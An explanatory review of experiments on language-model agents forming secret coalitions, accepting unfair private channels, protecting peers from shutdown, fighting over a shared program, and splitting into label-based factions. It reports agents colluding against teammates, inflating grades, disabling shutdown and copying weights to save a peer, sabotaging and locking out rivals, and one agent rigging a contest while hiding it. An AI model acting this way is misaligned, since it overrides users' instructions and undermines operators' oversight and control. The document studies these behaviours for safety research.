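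Among the 19 models, those whose messages became more collusive did not tend to gain more. Larger models gained less from the neutral channel than smaller ones. Among the six models that the researchers ran on all the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 consistently had a low coalition advantage, even when its prompt told it to collude.

### Coalitions that follow instructions

In the prompted runs, the researchers told the two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and should maximise its joint reward. Other, more aggressive prompts also called for deception and manipulation. With Kimi K2, the plain prompt gave the coalition a larger advantage than the aggressive ones. Some agents used persuasion without being told to. In one run, a coalition member persuaded an outsider to give up a ticket that the member's partner wanted. The outsider took another ticket, which it called expensive.

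A coalition's success depended heavily on what its members controlled. In the hospital task, the researchers gave each coalition one of three aims: to gain quietly without hurting the overall result, to gain no matter how much it hurt the others, or to damage the hospital system even if the coalition suffered too. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies reliably achieved their aims, but coalitions of ordinary departments often failed because they could do little except schedule patients badly.

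The evidence on persuasion is weaker. GPT-4.1-mini coalitions whose members posed as organisers cut their average regret from 6.6 to 3.2 when every agent communicated through a central one, but the same tactic raised it from 4.3 to 6.7 in a randomly connected network. Results varied so much between runs of the same condition that chance could explain much of both changes.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

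In two four-player games, Zeng and Rudzicz let agents choose whether to have a private channel, a choice the agents in *Colosseum* did not have. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card, and the next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses a challenge runs a higher risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Players can also freeze each other for a few turns.

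An agent could accept or refuse one of two tools: a private channel to a single partner, or a series of strategic hints that only the two partners would see. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and refusing carried no penalty. Ten of the twelve models accepted each tool at least 98% of the time. The smallest models received 500 offers of each tool, and the others received 100.

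The wording of the offer greatly affected acceptance rates, shown here for six of the models. Each cell gives the rate for the channel first, then for the hints.

| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral wording | Ethical concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100%, 98% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 3%, 0% |
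| Llama 3.1 8B | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 62%, 55% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0%, 0% | 58%, 90% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 49% | 0%, 0% |

The neutral wording still made clear that access was private and exclusive, but it didn't mention unfairness or use adversarial language. Both models that had refused the standard offer often accepted this one. Zeng and Rudzicz found that acceptance also depended on wording in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.

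Accepting a neutrally worded offer is weak evidence of bad intent, because a player could reasonably think the game permits a private channel. But it does show that we can't predict much about what a model would do in practice from its refusal of a tool described as unfair, since an attacker has no reason to describe it that way. Under the neutral wording, the two models accepted harmless analysis and guidance tools at most 37% of the time, less often than the collusive ones, so they weren't simply accepting every offer.

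Claude's refusals of the standard offer are also hard to interpret. It cited fairness as its reason, but it also refused every offer of a fair tool that was open to all players. Qwen2.5 72B is the better example of a model that distinguished fair tools from unfair ones, because it refused the unfair tools and always accepted the fair ones.

Agents might have accepted the channel partly out of deference, because the standard offer attributed it to the game's designer. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed this attribution, GPT-4.1 accepted only 52% of offers and Qwen2.5 7B accepted none. The other eight models that had accepted the standard offer still accepted at least 96% of the time, so deference can't be the main reason they accepted.

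Some models accepted the hints or the channel less often when they were not told to maximise survival and points. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of always, but it still accepted every offer of a channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hints and 68% for the channel. The eight models with openly available weights accepted as often without the instruction as with it.

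### How one refusal blocks an alliance

An agent that accepted a tool had to choose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner accepted a separate invitation. In the group of GPT-4.1, Gemini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude, GPT-4.1 chose Claude for 97% of the hints it accepted. Claude always declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an active alliance. Gemini mostly invited GPT-4.1, and 97% of its hint offers led to an active alliance.

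If GPT-4.1 had picked its partner at random, Claude would have blocked only a third of its alliances. The protection therefore depended on the other agents' odd preference for Claude, the one model that refuses. It also depended on the procedure ending after one refusal, but a determined agent could ask someone else.

Zeng and Rudzicz tested the effects on play with only four models, all small and old, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When agents had a private channel in Liar's Bar, the rate at which they challenged other players fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. Challenges fell similarly among agents given hints, but the hints told partners not to challenge each other, so that fall mainly shows that the agents followed instructions. Agents with a channel made such pacts themselves. About 74% of their 1,869 messages contained a promise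 not to challenge, and about 80% revealed the cards in an agent's hand.

### Protecting another model from shutdown

The players in these games had something to gain. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether a model would disobey its user to protect another model when it had not been given a reason to. The study covered eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

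In *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, an agent called the critic either grades a second agent's work or manages the server that holds that agent's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The critic learns about its past work with this peer from a company file or a stored memory, and in some runs from its prompt as well. The record includes a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one.

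The researchers looked for four kinds of disobedience in six scenarios. In two of them, the peer's work deserves a failing grade, which would get the peer shut down, and the critic could inflate the grade. In a third, the critic can also edit a settings file that controls whether the shutdown happens. A fourth tests whether the critic behaves differently when it believes people are monitoring it. In the last two, the critic has to clear a server and could copy the peer's weights elsewhere, even though its instructions exclude them or call for their deletion. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a version in which a fictional company called OpenBrain orders Gemini 3 Pro to decommission the server.

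All eight models protected the peer in some way, and with cooperative peers the rate reached 99%. According to a summary by the Lifeboat Foundation, Gemini 3 Flash tried to disable the shutdown in 15% of runs with an uncooperative peer and in almost all runs with a cooperative one. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused the task openly, objecting that the shutdown was unethical. These refusals also obstruct the operator, but the operator can see them.

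Here, one agent helped another against the operator's interests. This wasn't collusion in the usual sense, because the peer took no part, but it suggests that an agent might side with another agent even when nobody has promised it anything in return.

### Does the story explain the result?

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the central tests on five models and confirmed that they protect cooperative peers more, though not always at the original rates. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original results, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged setup, they also got different results. The model behind the online service may have changed, so the most striking rates for Gemini describe one version at one time.

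The replication also tested whether models are loyal to other AI systems in particular. It replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the same history of cooperation. Across four models, the difference in how they treated the AI and the human was not significant. Fortune (2026) had quoted the original researchers as suggesting that the behaviour might be "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or a kind of AI solidarity. The result favours the first explanation.

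Dawn Song, who led the original research, emphasised in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting the peer. But the scenarios strongly suggest it. The critic reads about a trusted colleague, learns that the colleague faces shutdown, and has the means to prevent it. A model trained on human stories could recognise this plot and write the expected next scene. The effect of the trust score doesn't rule this out, because a model playing a role would also treat a friend better than an enemy.

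The models' written reasoning helps only a little to explain why they disobeyed. In 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 disobeyed, it noted the conflict with its instructions and justified its action. So it had not misunderstood the task, but a model acting out a story would write the same kind of justification. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peer more often, but made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 do so less often.

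According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Potter and colleagues also found the behaviour in OpenCode, a real coding tool. Using a real tool makes the software more realistic, but not necessarily the situation. It therefore remains plausible that the agents were role-playing, and neither study contains a test that rules this out. Role-play could still cause harm, because an agent with real access to a server copies a real file whatever its reason. But it would make the laboratory rates a poor guide to ordinary work, where an agent seldom reads that a trusted colleague is about to be shut down.

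### How far did the researchers prompt the behaviour?

The studies left different decisions to the agents.

| Test | What the researchers supplied | What the agents decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Colosseum*, prompted | A private channel, a secret coalition and its aim | How to carry out the aim |
| *Colosseum*, unprompted | A private channel | Whether to plan against the team, and whether to act on the plan |
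| Zeng and Rudzicz | A competitive game and the offer of a secret tool | Whether to accept, and whom to invite |
| *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* | A task, a history with a peer and the prospect of its shutdown | Whether to obey the user |

The unprompted version of *Colosseum* gave agents the least encouragement and produced the weakest effect. Its agents shared a goal and had nothing obvious to gain from betraying it. Zeng and Rudzicz's players were rivals from the start, which makes their near-universal acceptance less surprising and the results a better guide to markets than to teams that work for one operator. Of the three studies, only the one on peer protection tested whether agents would directly disobey a user without first assigning them a competing goal, but its scenarios gave them a strong emotional cue instead.

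In *Colosseum* and in Zeng and Rudzicz's games, the researchers also gave the agents a way to coordinate secretly. The agents never had to find each other or build a channel, which is a large part of forming a conspiracy. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* points out that the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack did that part themselves, by setting up a message board that nobody had authorised.

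## Which alliances form when agents want different things?

Theory often can't predict which agents will ally, and in some simple games a better offer can break any alliance. In experiments with language models, researchers have mostly studied an easier question, whether agents stop wanting to change groups. In an experiment by Anthropic, three agents with incompatible instructions fought over one program, and in some runs they ended the conflict by abandoning what two of their three users had asked for.

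### The value of a coalition and the core

Cooperative game theory studies groups whose members can make binding agreements. It assigns each coalition S a value v(S), the total payoff its members can secure without anyone else's help. A division of the payoff is in the core if the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S), so no coalition could secure more by leaving.

Suppose agents A, B and C divide a budget of 100 dollars by majority vote. One agent alone can secure nothing, but any two can vote themselves the whole 100. A division in the core would have to satisfy three conditions:

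x(A) + x(B) ≥ 100, x(A) + x(C) ≥ 100, x(B) + x(C) ≥ 100.

Each agent appears in two of the inequalities, so adding them gives twice the total of the shares on the left and 300 on the right. The shares would have to total at least 150 dollars, but there are only 100 to divide, so the core is empty.

Bargaining can therefore go on forever. If A and B agree on 50 each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A, which now has nothing, can offer C 50 and keep 50. Then B has nothing and can make an offer of its own. Equal thirds don't last either, because any two agents can vote themselves 50 each.

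An alliance may still survive if its members think ahead. When C offers B 60, B can foresee that A will respond by offering C 50, which would leave B with nothing, so B may keep its 50. But the same reasoning protects any pair that has agreed on an equal split, so we can't use it to predict which pair will form. That may depend on something as trivial as who makes the first offer.

The core is empty because each pair can secure more than two thirds of the total. If no pair could secure more than that, a stable division would exist. For example, if a pair could secure only 60 out of 100, an equal split would be in the core because it gives every pair about 67.

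The voting rule matters too. If A has a veto, B and C can get nothing without A, and the only division in the core gives A all 100. If B received anything, A and C could do better by leaving B out. An agent that controls a shared resource can have this kind of power. This fits the result in *Colosseum* that hospital coalitions reliably succeeded when they included the agent in charge of supplies. If all three agents must agree, every division of the 100 is in the core.

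All of this assumes that agents can bind themselves to an agreement. AI agents often can't, as the broken vending-machine cartels showed.

### Choosing a group

Sometimes agents can't bargain over shares and can choose only whom to work with. A hedonic game models this situation. Each agent ranks the groups it could belong to and doesn't care how agents outside its group organise themselves.

A division of the agents into groups is Nash-stable if no single agent would rather move to another existing group or work alone. It is core-stable if no set of agents would all rather leave their groups and form a new one together.

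*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives an example in which no division of the agents into groups is Nash-stable. A strong agent has skill 1 and a weak agent has skill 0.4. A group's value is its best member's skill minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3, where k is the number of members, and the members share this value equally.

| | Strong agent earns | Weak agent earns |
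|---|---|---|
| Apart | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Together | 0.32 | 0.32 |

When a weak agent and a strong agent are apart, the weak one wants to join the strong one, but once they are together, the strong one wants to leave. Staying apart would be stable if the strong agent could refuse newcomers. It is also core-stable, because a new pair can form only if both agents agree.

A division can also be Nash-stable without being core-stable. Suppose A works with C, and B works with D. A and B would rather work with each other, but no agent wants to work alone or in a group of three. No agent gains by moving on its own, although A and B would gain by leaving together. Guo (2026) acknowledges in *The Deterministic Horizon* that a Nash-stable division may leave a subgroup with a reason to defect. Because colluding agents act together, Nash stability does little to rule out collusion.

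### Six language models sort themselves into groups

Guo and colleagues tested whether language-model agents form Nash-stable groups. They used six agents, two built on each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each agent had a score between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group's score in each field was that of its best member, and its value was the average of the three scores minus the coordination cost from the example above.

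In each episode, the agents had to form groups to answer a question. They saw the current groups and said whether they wanted to stay or move, and one agent moved per round. The episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers ran 200 questions twice under each of six conditions, for a total of 2,400 episodes.

The Coalition-of-Thought prompting protocol takes an agent through five steps. The agent lists the members' skills, looks for gaps and overlaps, estimates how well each group would perform, considers the overhead of coordination, and then states its preference.

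| Condition | Episodes with Nash-stable groups | Consistency of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| Each agent joins the group that pays it most now | 52.1% | 0.71 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 0.79 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 |

Consistency is how often an agent gives the same answer when the researchers repeat a question. It rises with stability across the table, and Guo and colleagues conclude that consistent preferences matter more for stability than good ones. An agent whose preferences keep changing also keeps switching groups, and in one unstable episode an agent repeatedly joined and left the same group.

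With the new protocol, agents that all used Claude reached stable groups in 81.2% of episodes, more often than the mixed set, but the mixed set answered questions more accurately. Stability fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

### What the stability guarantees depend on

Guo and colleagues assume that agents are only roughly rational. An agent reliably prefers the better of two groups only if its payoffs in them differ by more than a margin of error ε. Their first theorem states that if ε is less than half of δ, the smallest difference between any two unequal payoffs, then a Nash-stable division exists and agents can find it by moving one at a time.

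The theorem also requires every move that benefits an agent to increase the total value of all the groups. The strong and weak agents violate this condition because the weak agent gains by joining the strong one even though the total falls from 1.10 to 0.63.

The researchers put δ at about 0.08, so ε would have to be below 0.04. They measured ε at 0.14 to 0.22, depending on the model, so the guarantee doesn't cover the models they tested, as they acknowledge. ε may have to be even lower, because their published skill scores imply that some payoffs differ by only 0.003.

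Their second theorem replaces certainty with a minimum probability of stability. They count five close decisions, on which agents are 86% consistent, and ten easy ones, on which agents are 98% consistent. If the decisions are independent, the minimum is

0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35.

The observed rate of 73.2% is well above the minimum calculated with a factor of 0.90, the share of consistent episodes that ended in stable groups. But that factor comes from the experiment itself. The theorem guarantees only 0.38, which lowers the minimum to about 15%, less than the rate at which random groups were stable.

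The payoffs raise a more serious problem. By the published formula and scores, each of the six agents would earn at least 0.51 alone and at most 0.20 in any group, so the only Nash-stable outcome is for all six to work alone. Yet the average group had 2.1 members. The researchers checked stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so an agent that always answered "stay" would count as perfectly stable. The 73.2% therefore measures how often agents were content to stay, whether or not staying was in their interest.

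The exact rate is also uncertain. Guo's thesis reports 73.2% for a set of games with 4, 8 and 16 agents, but the paper reports the same figure for six agents and finds that stability depends on the number of agents.

The model is of little use for studying secret alliances because it assumes that agents report their preferences honestly and belong to exactly one group. Members of a secret coalition belong to both their team and the coalition, and they hide the second membership.

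### Why trial and error often fails to produce alliances

Before language models, researchers studied whether agents could learn to form alliances through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) examined games in which one player's gain is always another's loss. Two players may gain at a third's expense by cooperating, but each may have an incentive to exploit its partner, or to withhold cooperation in case its partner does the same. Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma, and they found one in 54% of 1,000 randomly generated symmetric three-player games.

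In one game, three players share one point, and each chooses 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, each gets a third of a point. Otherwise, the player who chose differently gets nothing and the other two get half a point each. If one player always chooses 0, the other two could both choose 1 and get half a point each, instead of the third they would each get by also choosing 0.

But an agent that chooses 1 takes a risk. Suppose it expects its partner to choose 1 with probability x. Choosing 1 then earns x/2 on average, and choosing 0 earns x/2 + (1 − x)/3. Choosing 0 is better unless the agent is certain that its partner will choose 1. As predicted, the learning agents ended up copying the stubborn player unless they started in the alliance. Hughes and colleagues then let agents sign binding contracts about their actions. In a simple model of economic competition, agents with contracts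 did better than agents without them.

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) instead changed the training so that agents shared their rewards in random proportions in each game. Each agent had only a noisy signal of who shared with whom, so it had to work out from the others' behaviour who was on its side.

Baker then tested the agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no shared rewards. Agents with conventional selfish training always defected, while Baker's agents cooperated with each other and retaliated against a program that always defected. In a version with three agents, an agent that had only watched a player's games against others usually treated that player according to its behavior in those games. Agents also cooperated more with a former partner than with a known defector, though far from perfectly. Baker reports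 that the same training led agents to form teams in more complex environments.

These agents were small networks that each learned a particular game. Later work has often used language models, which were trained on text that describes human alliances. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) describes an earlier system, POLCA, that simulates negotiations between several political parties and compares the results with real governments.

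Van Mulders and colleagues simulated the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders. They trained copies of the model Gemma 3 on the manifestos of three parties, which fixed each agent's interests in advance. The alliance was also fixed, so the simulation only shows who gets their way within it. Across three runs, the largest party, N-VA, accounted for 40.0% of the influence that the researchers could trace to a party, compared with 31.8% for CD&V and 28.2% for Open Vld. N-VA held half of the coalition's seats, but its model also drafted the agreement. Some of its influence may have come from that role, since an untuned model that did the drafting in early tests favoured moderate parties.

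### Three agents fight over one program

In Anthropic's conflict experiment, agents had to rewrite the same program in different languages, and nobody assigned them allies. Each episode used three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and the original Python program ran on a fourth. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

The agents, which took their rivals' interference to be deliberate, disrupted each other's work, disguised their own activity and sometimes locked the others out.

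Agents could reward an ally with the 100 dollars but not with the program, because an agent that helped a rival's language win would still fail at its own task. Two agents therefore had little reason to team up against the third. But each could undo the others' work, so none could finish until one gained control or all three agreed. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four categories.

| Outcome | What happened | Likely result for the three users |
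|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent took away the others' access | One user gets the requested language |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up | One user gets the requested language |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to a resolution | Depends on the terms |
| No settlement | The conflict was still going on when time ran out | Nobody gets a reliable result |

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or, in dozens of cases, were still unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models reached an outcome within two hours.

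The 98% truce rate makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first ended the conflict by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic classified these runs by how they ended, so the truce rate doesn't show how much damage the agents did along the way. Anthropic cautions that the Mythos models were not strictly better at resolving conflict, because they often succeeded in locking out the others first.

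### What came before a truce

Agents that stopped fighting had usually recognised that the others were following different instructions and were not hostile. They left messages in the project's change log or in text files, and in many runs they apologised. They also removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

Anthropic suspects that an agent needs to consider what the others want and how they will react, and needs the judgement to stop and defer to a person when its instructions turn out to be ambiguous. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed at the first. A more capable agent won't necessarily do either, and it can take forceful action sooner.

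This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Agents that had begun to talk would learn about each other's instructions, so understanding may have been a result of the negotiations as well as a cause. A better test would be to tell some agents at the start that the others had conflicting instructions. If misunderstanding causes the fighting, these agents should fight much less. If they fight just as much, the more likely cause is that they put their own task above everything else.

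Truces may also be easier between copies of one model. Three copies can arrive at similar ideas of a fair settlement, much as copies in Anthropic's other experiments chose the same name for a branch of code. Each run used only one model, so we can't infer from the results how often a Claude agent would reach a truce with an agent from another company. A fight was also unusually likely, because the researchers assigned conflicting tasks and gave the agents extensive control over the shared machine. Anthropic says that behaviour in real deployments inspired the experiment.

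### Does a truce serve the operators?

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict by agreeing to compare how well the program ran in each language and keep the winner. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and wrote in its reasoning that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". After Rust won, the other two agents gave up control of the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

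The contest ended the sabotage, and the losers kept their word. But nobody had asked their users whether they accepted the contest or its terms.

Whether the users would have agreed depends on how much they minded losing. Suppose a user values getting the requested language at 1, leaving the program in Python at 0, and getting somebody else's language at −d. In a fair contest, each of the three users wins a third of the time, so the expected value is

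(1 − 2d)/3.

This is positive only if d is less than 1/2. A user who merely prefers one language might accept the contest, but one whose engineers can't maintain the winning language would rather have the agents stop and leave the program as it was. The likely losers of a rigged contest would have even less reason to agree. An agent usually doesn't know d, so it has good reason to ask its user before making a deal.

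If all three users work for the same company, a truce is more likely to help them. The company wants one working program, and two of the three assignments were probably a mistake. But someone at the company still needs to learn about the mistake, and if the contest runs smoothly, no one may notice it.

The contest doesn't quite fit the definition of collusion, because the two losing agents gained little beyond an end to the fighting. But it harms users in a similar way, because the agents agreed among themselves to set aside what their users wanted. A truce serves operators best when the agents stop the damage, restore the program and report the conflict, so that people can choose the language. Anthropic's 98% figure includes both these truces and those in which the agents picked the winner themselves.

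## Why do groups with a shared goal still split into factions?

The agents that Anthropic set to rewrite one program had incompatible instructions, which is enough to cause conflict. But groups can also split when all their members have the same task. In one set of experiments, agents sided with peers that had the same label as they did, even when the label was false. In another, unlabeled copies of a single model split because they had seen different parts of the evidence.

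### Two older explanations

In experiments published from 1970 onwards, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues tested how little it takes for people to favour their own group. They sorted schoolboys into two groups on a trivial pretext, such as which of two painters they preferred. Each boy then divided small sums of money between other boys, whom he knew only by number and group, and could not give any to himself. The boys gave more to members of their own group, and many accepted a smaller sum for their group if this put it further ahead of the other one. These experiments, whose design is known as the minimal group paradigm, showed that people can favour their own group because of a label, without any quarrel, shared history or personal gain.

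The bounded-confidence model, which Deffuant and colleagues introduced in 2000, produces camps without any labels. Each agent holds an opinion between 0 and 1, and agents meet in random pairs. If their opinions x and y differ by less than a threshold d, both move towards each other:

new x = x + μ(y − x), new y = y + μ(x − y).

If two agents' opinions differ by more than a threshold, neither opinion changes. In *Persuasion dynamics*, the threshold represents an agent's openness or tolerance. The parameter μ, which is at most 0.5, mainly determines how quickly opinions settle, according to the review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007).

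Here is a case with four agents, d = 0.25 and μ = 0.5, so that two agents within tolerance meet exactly halfway.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A meets B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C meets D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

At the start, B and C were only 0.2 apart and could have compromised. B then agreed with A, which moved it too far from C to compromise. The two pairs are now 0.4 apart, and no further meeting can change anything. The group has split permanently even though every meeting led to agreement.

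The order of meetings matters in a group this small. If B and C had met first, both would have moved to 0.5 and left A and D alone at the edges. With d = 0.45, all four would eventually reach 0.5. In larger simulations, *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics* finds that the number of clusters is roughly 1/(2d), rounded down, which gives two for d = 0.25.

If labels cause the split, the camps should match the labels, whatever the members think. If limited tolerance causes it, the members must disagree from the start, and the camps should match their opinions.

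### Two games that reward nobody for taking sides

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether labels can split a group of language-model agents. They built groups of 9 agents from three model families, 12 from four and 25 from five. The families were Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron and Qwen, with GLM added only in the groups of 25. Some groups had equal numbers from each family, and others had unequal numbers, such as four, three and two in a group of nine.

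In every round, each agent cast a vote and sent it with a short message to two peers of its choice. Games were limited to 20 rounds, or 30 for exclusion with 25 agents. In the leader-election game, the group had to elect a representative with at least 75% of the votes. In the exclusion game, the agents voted to remove one another, and each removal needed about two thirds of the votes. The group won if it shrank to the size of its smallest original family within the limit. The group succeeded or failed as a whole, and no agent earned anything for helping its own family.

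The researchers varied what they told the agents about each other. In unlabelled runs, a peer appeared only as a number. In labelled runs, the prompt told each agent its own family and listed its peers' families, for example "agent_0 (Qwen)". In mislabelled runs, the researchers shuffled the family names so that every agent had the wrong one. They ran each configuration 50 times.

### How to detect a faction in a record of votes

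To measure who sided with whom, Del Giudice and colleagues built an agreement graph, a network in which the link from A to B has the weight

w(A→B) = (times B's next vote matched the vote A had sent) ÷ (times A wrote to B).

If A writes to B in four rounds and B then votes as A did in three of them, the weight is 0.75. The count leaves out rounds after which B was no longer in the game.

Their first measure is a homophily ratio, the average weight between agents with the same label divided by the average weight between agents with different labels. Pairs in which one agent never wrote to the other count as zero, so the ratio reflects contact as well as agreement. Suppose agents write to half of the peers with their own label and a quarter of the others, and recipients adopt the vote 60% of the time in both cases. The averages are then 0.30 and 0.15, so the ratio is 2 even though agents were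 no more persuasive to their own side.

The second measure is whether the group forms communities that match the labels. A standard algorithm searched each graph for clusters of agents that agreed unusually often, without using the labels. Adjusted mutual information then measured how well the clusters matched the labels, with a score of about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

The researchers reported factionalism only if a configuration passed four statistical tests, two on each measure, after correcting for multiple testing. They set this strict rule because either measure alone can mislead. Agents might slightly prefer their own label without forming camps, and a few clusters might match the labels by chance.

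### Agents followed false labels

All 24 labelled or mislabelled experiments met the rule, and none of the 12 unlabelled ones did. The table gives the range of match scores across group sizes.

| What agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | Those names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
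| False family names | The false names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| False family names | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |
| Colours that cut across families | The colours | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

With true names, the homophily ratio was 1.65 to 2.46 in leader election and 2.98 to 4.72 in exclusion. Groups with equal numbers from each family split as strongly as the others, so the split did not depend on one family having the most members.

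When the names were false, the clusters matched the true families well enough to meet the rule in only two experiments, both with families of four, three and two. This happened because, with those sizes, every agent can get a wrong name only if all members of one true family get the same wrong name, so the false groups partly reproduce the real ones.

Colours such as teal and coral were a further check on whether agents were relying on what they had read about Qwen or GPT. The agents also split by colour, and exclusion matched false colours even more closely than false family names.

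A false label could completely replace an agent's real identity. One Qwen model labelled as GPT switched its vote in a leader election because "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence". Models have little means of noticing such a mistake. When Del Giudice and colleagues asked models which family they belonged to, those without a label named the right one in 35% of answers. Models with a false label repeated it in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%.

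Shared writing style can't explain why factions followed false family labels. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to its peers' messages. Models assigned slightly higher probability to messages from their own family, but this preference followed the true families regardless of the labels. The pattern of factions also persisted when the researchers removed Gemma from the groups or gave every model the same sampling settings.

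The finding that unlabelled groups had no factions applies only to factions along family lines, because without labels the researchers could only compare the clusters with the true families. An unlabelled group might have split along other lines, such as between supporters of two early candidates, and still have scored near zero. In leader election, any such split was temporary, because at least 99% of unlabelled groups elected someone.

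### What the split cost the group

Each cell in the table below gives the average for unlabelled groups, then for groups with true labels. Tokens are the pieces of text the models generate. Failed runs count as lasting the full number of rounds. The last game is a variant based on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

| Game | Agents | Rounds | Tokens (thousands) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
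| Leader election | 9 | 6.9, 9.8 | 91, 161 | 100%, 96% |
| | 12 | 7.2, 10.5 | 114, 208 | 99%, 86% |
| | 25 | 7.9, 10.9 | 216, 403 | 99%, 84% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 12.0, 13.9 | 166, 227 | 100%, 89% |
| | 12 | 17.3, 18.8 | 219, 295 | 83%, 50% |
| | 25 | 29.9, 30.0 | 623, 711 | 8%, 0% |
| Science questions | 9 | 8.4, 11.0 | 316, 346 | 82%, 75% |
| | 12 | 12.6, 14.5 | 395, 430 | 72%, 64% |

Del Giudice and colleagues report that, in the first two games, labelled runs took 30% more rounds and used 55% more tokens than unlabelled runs, and succeeded 81% of the time rather than 96%. The success figures leave out exclusion with 25 agents, where only 8 of 100 unlabelled runs succeeded and no labelled run did. That setting is too hard to show how much labels matter.

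The voting rule helps explain the delay in leader election. In a group of nine with three agents per family, a candidate needs seven votes, so even a united family must win over four outsiders. Each family can also block the others for a while. With 25 agents, a candidate needed 19 votes, and the largest family had nine members.

The fall in success from 83% to 50% in exclusion with 12 agents is partly due to the deadline. These groups had to remove nine or ten members in 20 rounds, and without labels they took 17.3 rounds on average. Labels added only about a round and a half, but many groups had no rounds to spare. Many of the groups that failed might have succeeded with a longer limit.

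In the science version, agents discussed a question and elected a representative, whose answer became the group's. The clusters again matched the labels, with scores of 0.28 to 0.40 for true names. In one run, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent with a wrong one because it considered Qwen models usually reliable. It wrote to two Qwen agents, received the wrong answer from both and adopted it. The group elected the agent with the wrong answer with seven of the nine votes. The lower success rate doesn't show how often this happened, because a group also failed if it elected nobody.

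### Do agents favour their own side or just need a shortcut?

The agents behaved much like Tajfel's schoolboys, and a model could have learned this behaviour from human writing. But the leader election differed from his experiments in that the winner would become the group's only direct channel to humans and pass on their orders. An agent could see this as power worth winning for its own kind. Unlabelled runs used the same prompt, so this prize can't have produced the factions by itself, but it may have made the labels matter more. Factions also formed over the science questions, which offered no such power.

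The labels may also have mattered because the agents had little else to go on. Each agent had to choose two of eight unknown peers to write to, and in labelled runs only a family name distinguished them at first. Writing to peers with the same name is an easy rule, and it could produce camps through contact alone. Del Giudice and colleagues tested whether labels also affected persuasion by measuring the probability an agent's model assigned to each peer's vote just before the agent cast its own. On average, the model assigned higher probability to votes from peers with the same visible label. But the agent had read only the messages sent to it, so some of this difference could also come from contact.

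A better test would assign each agent's contacts at random and keep the labels visible. If the factions disappeared, it would mean agents had mainly used the labels to decide whom to write to. Another test would add a more informative cue, such as each peer's record of correct answers. Agents doing real work often know who is good at what, and that knowledge might outweigh a family name.

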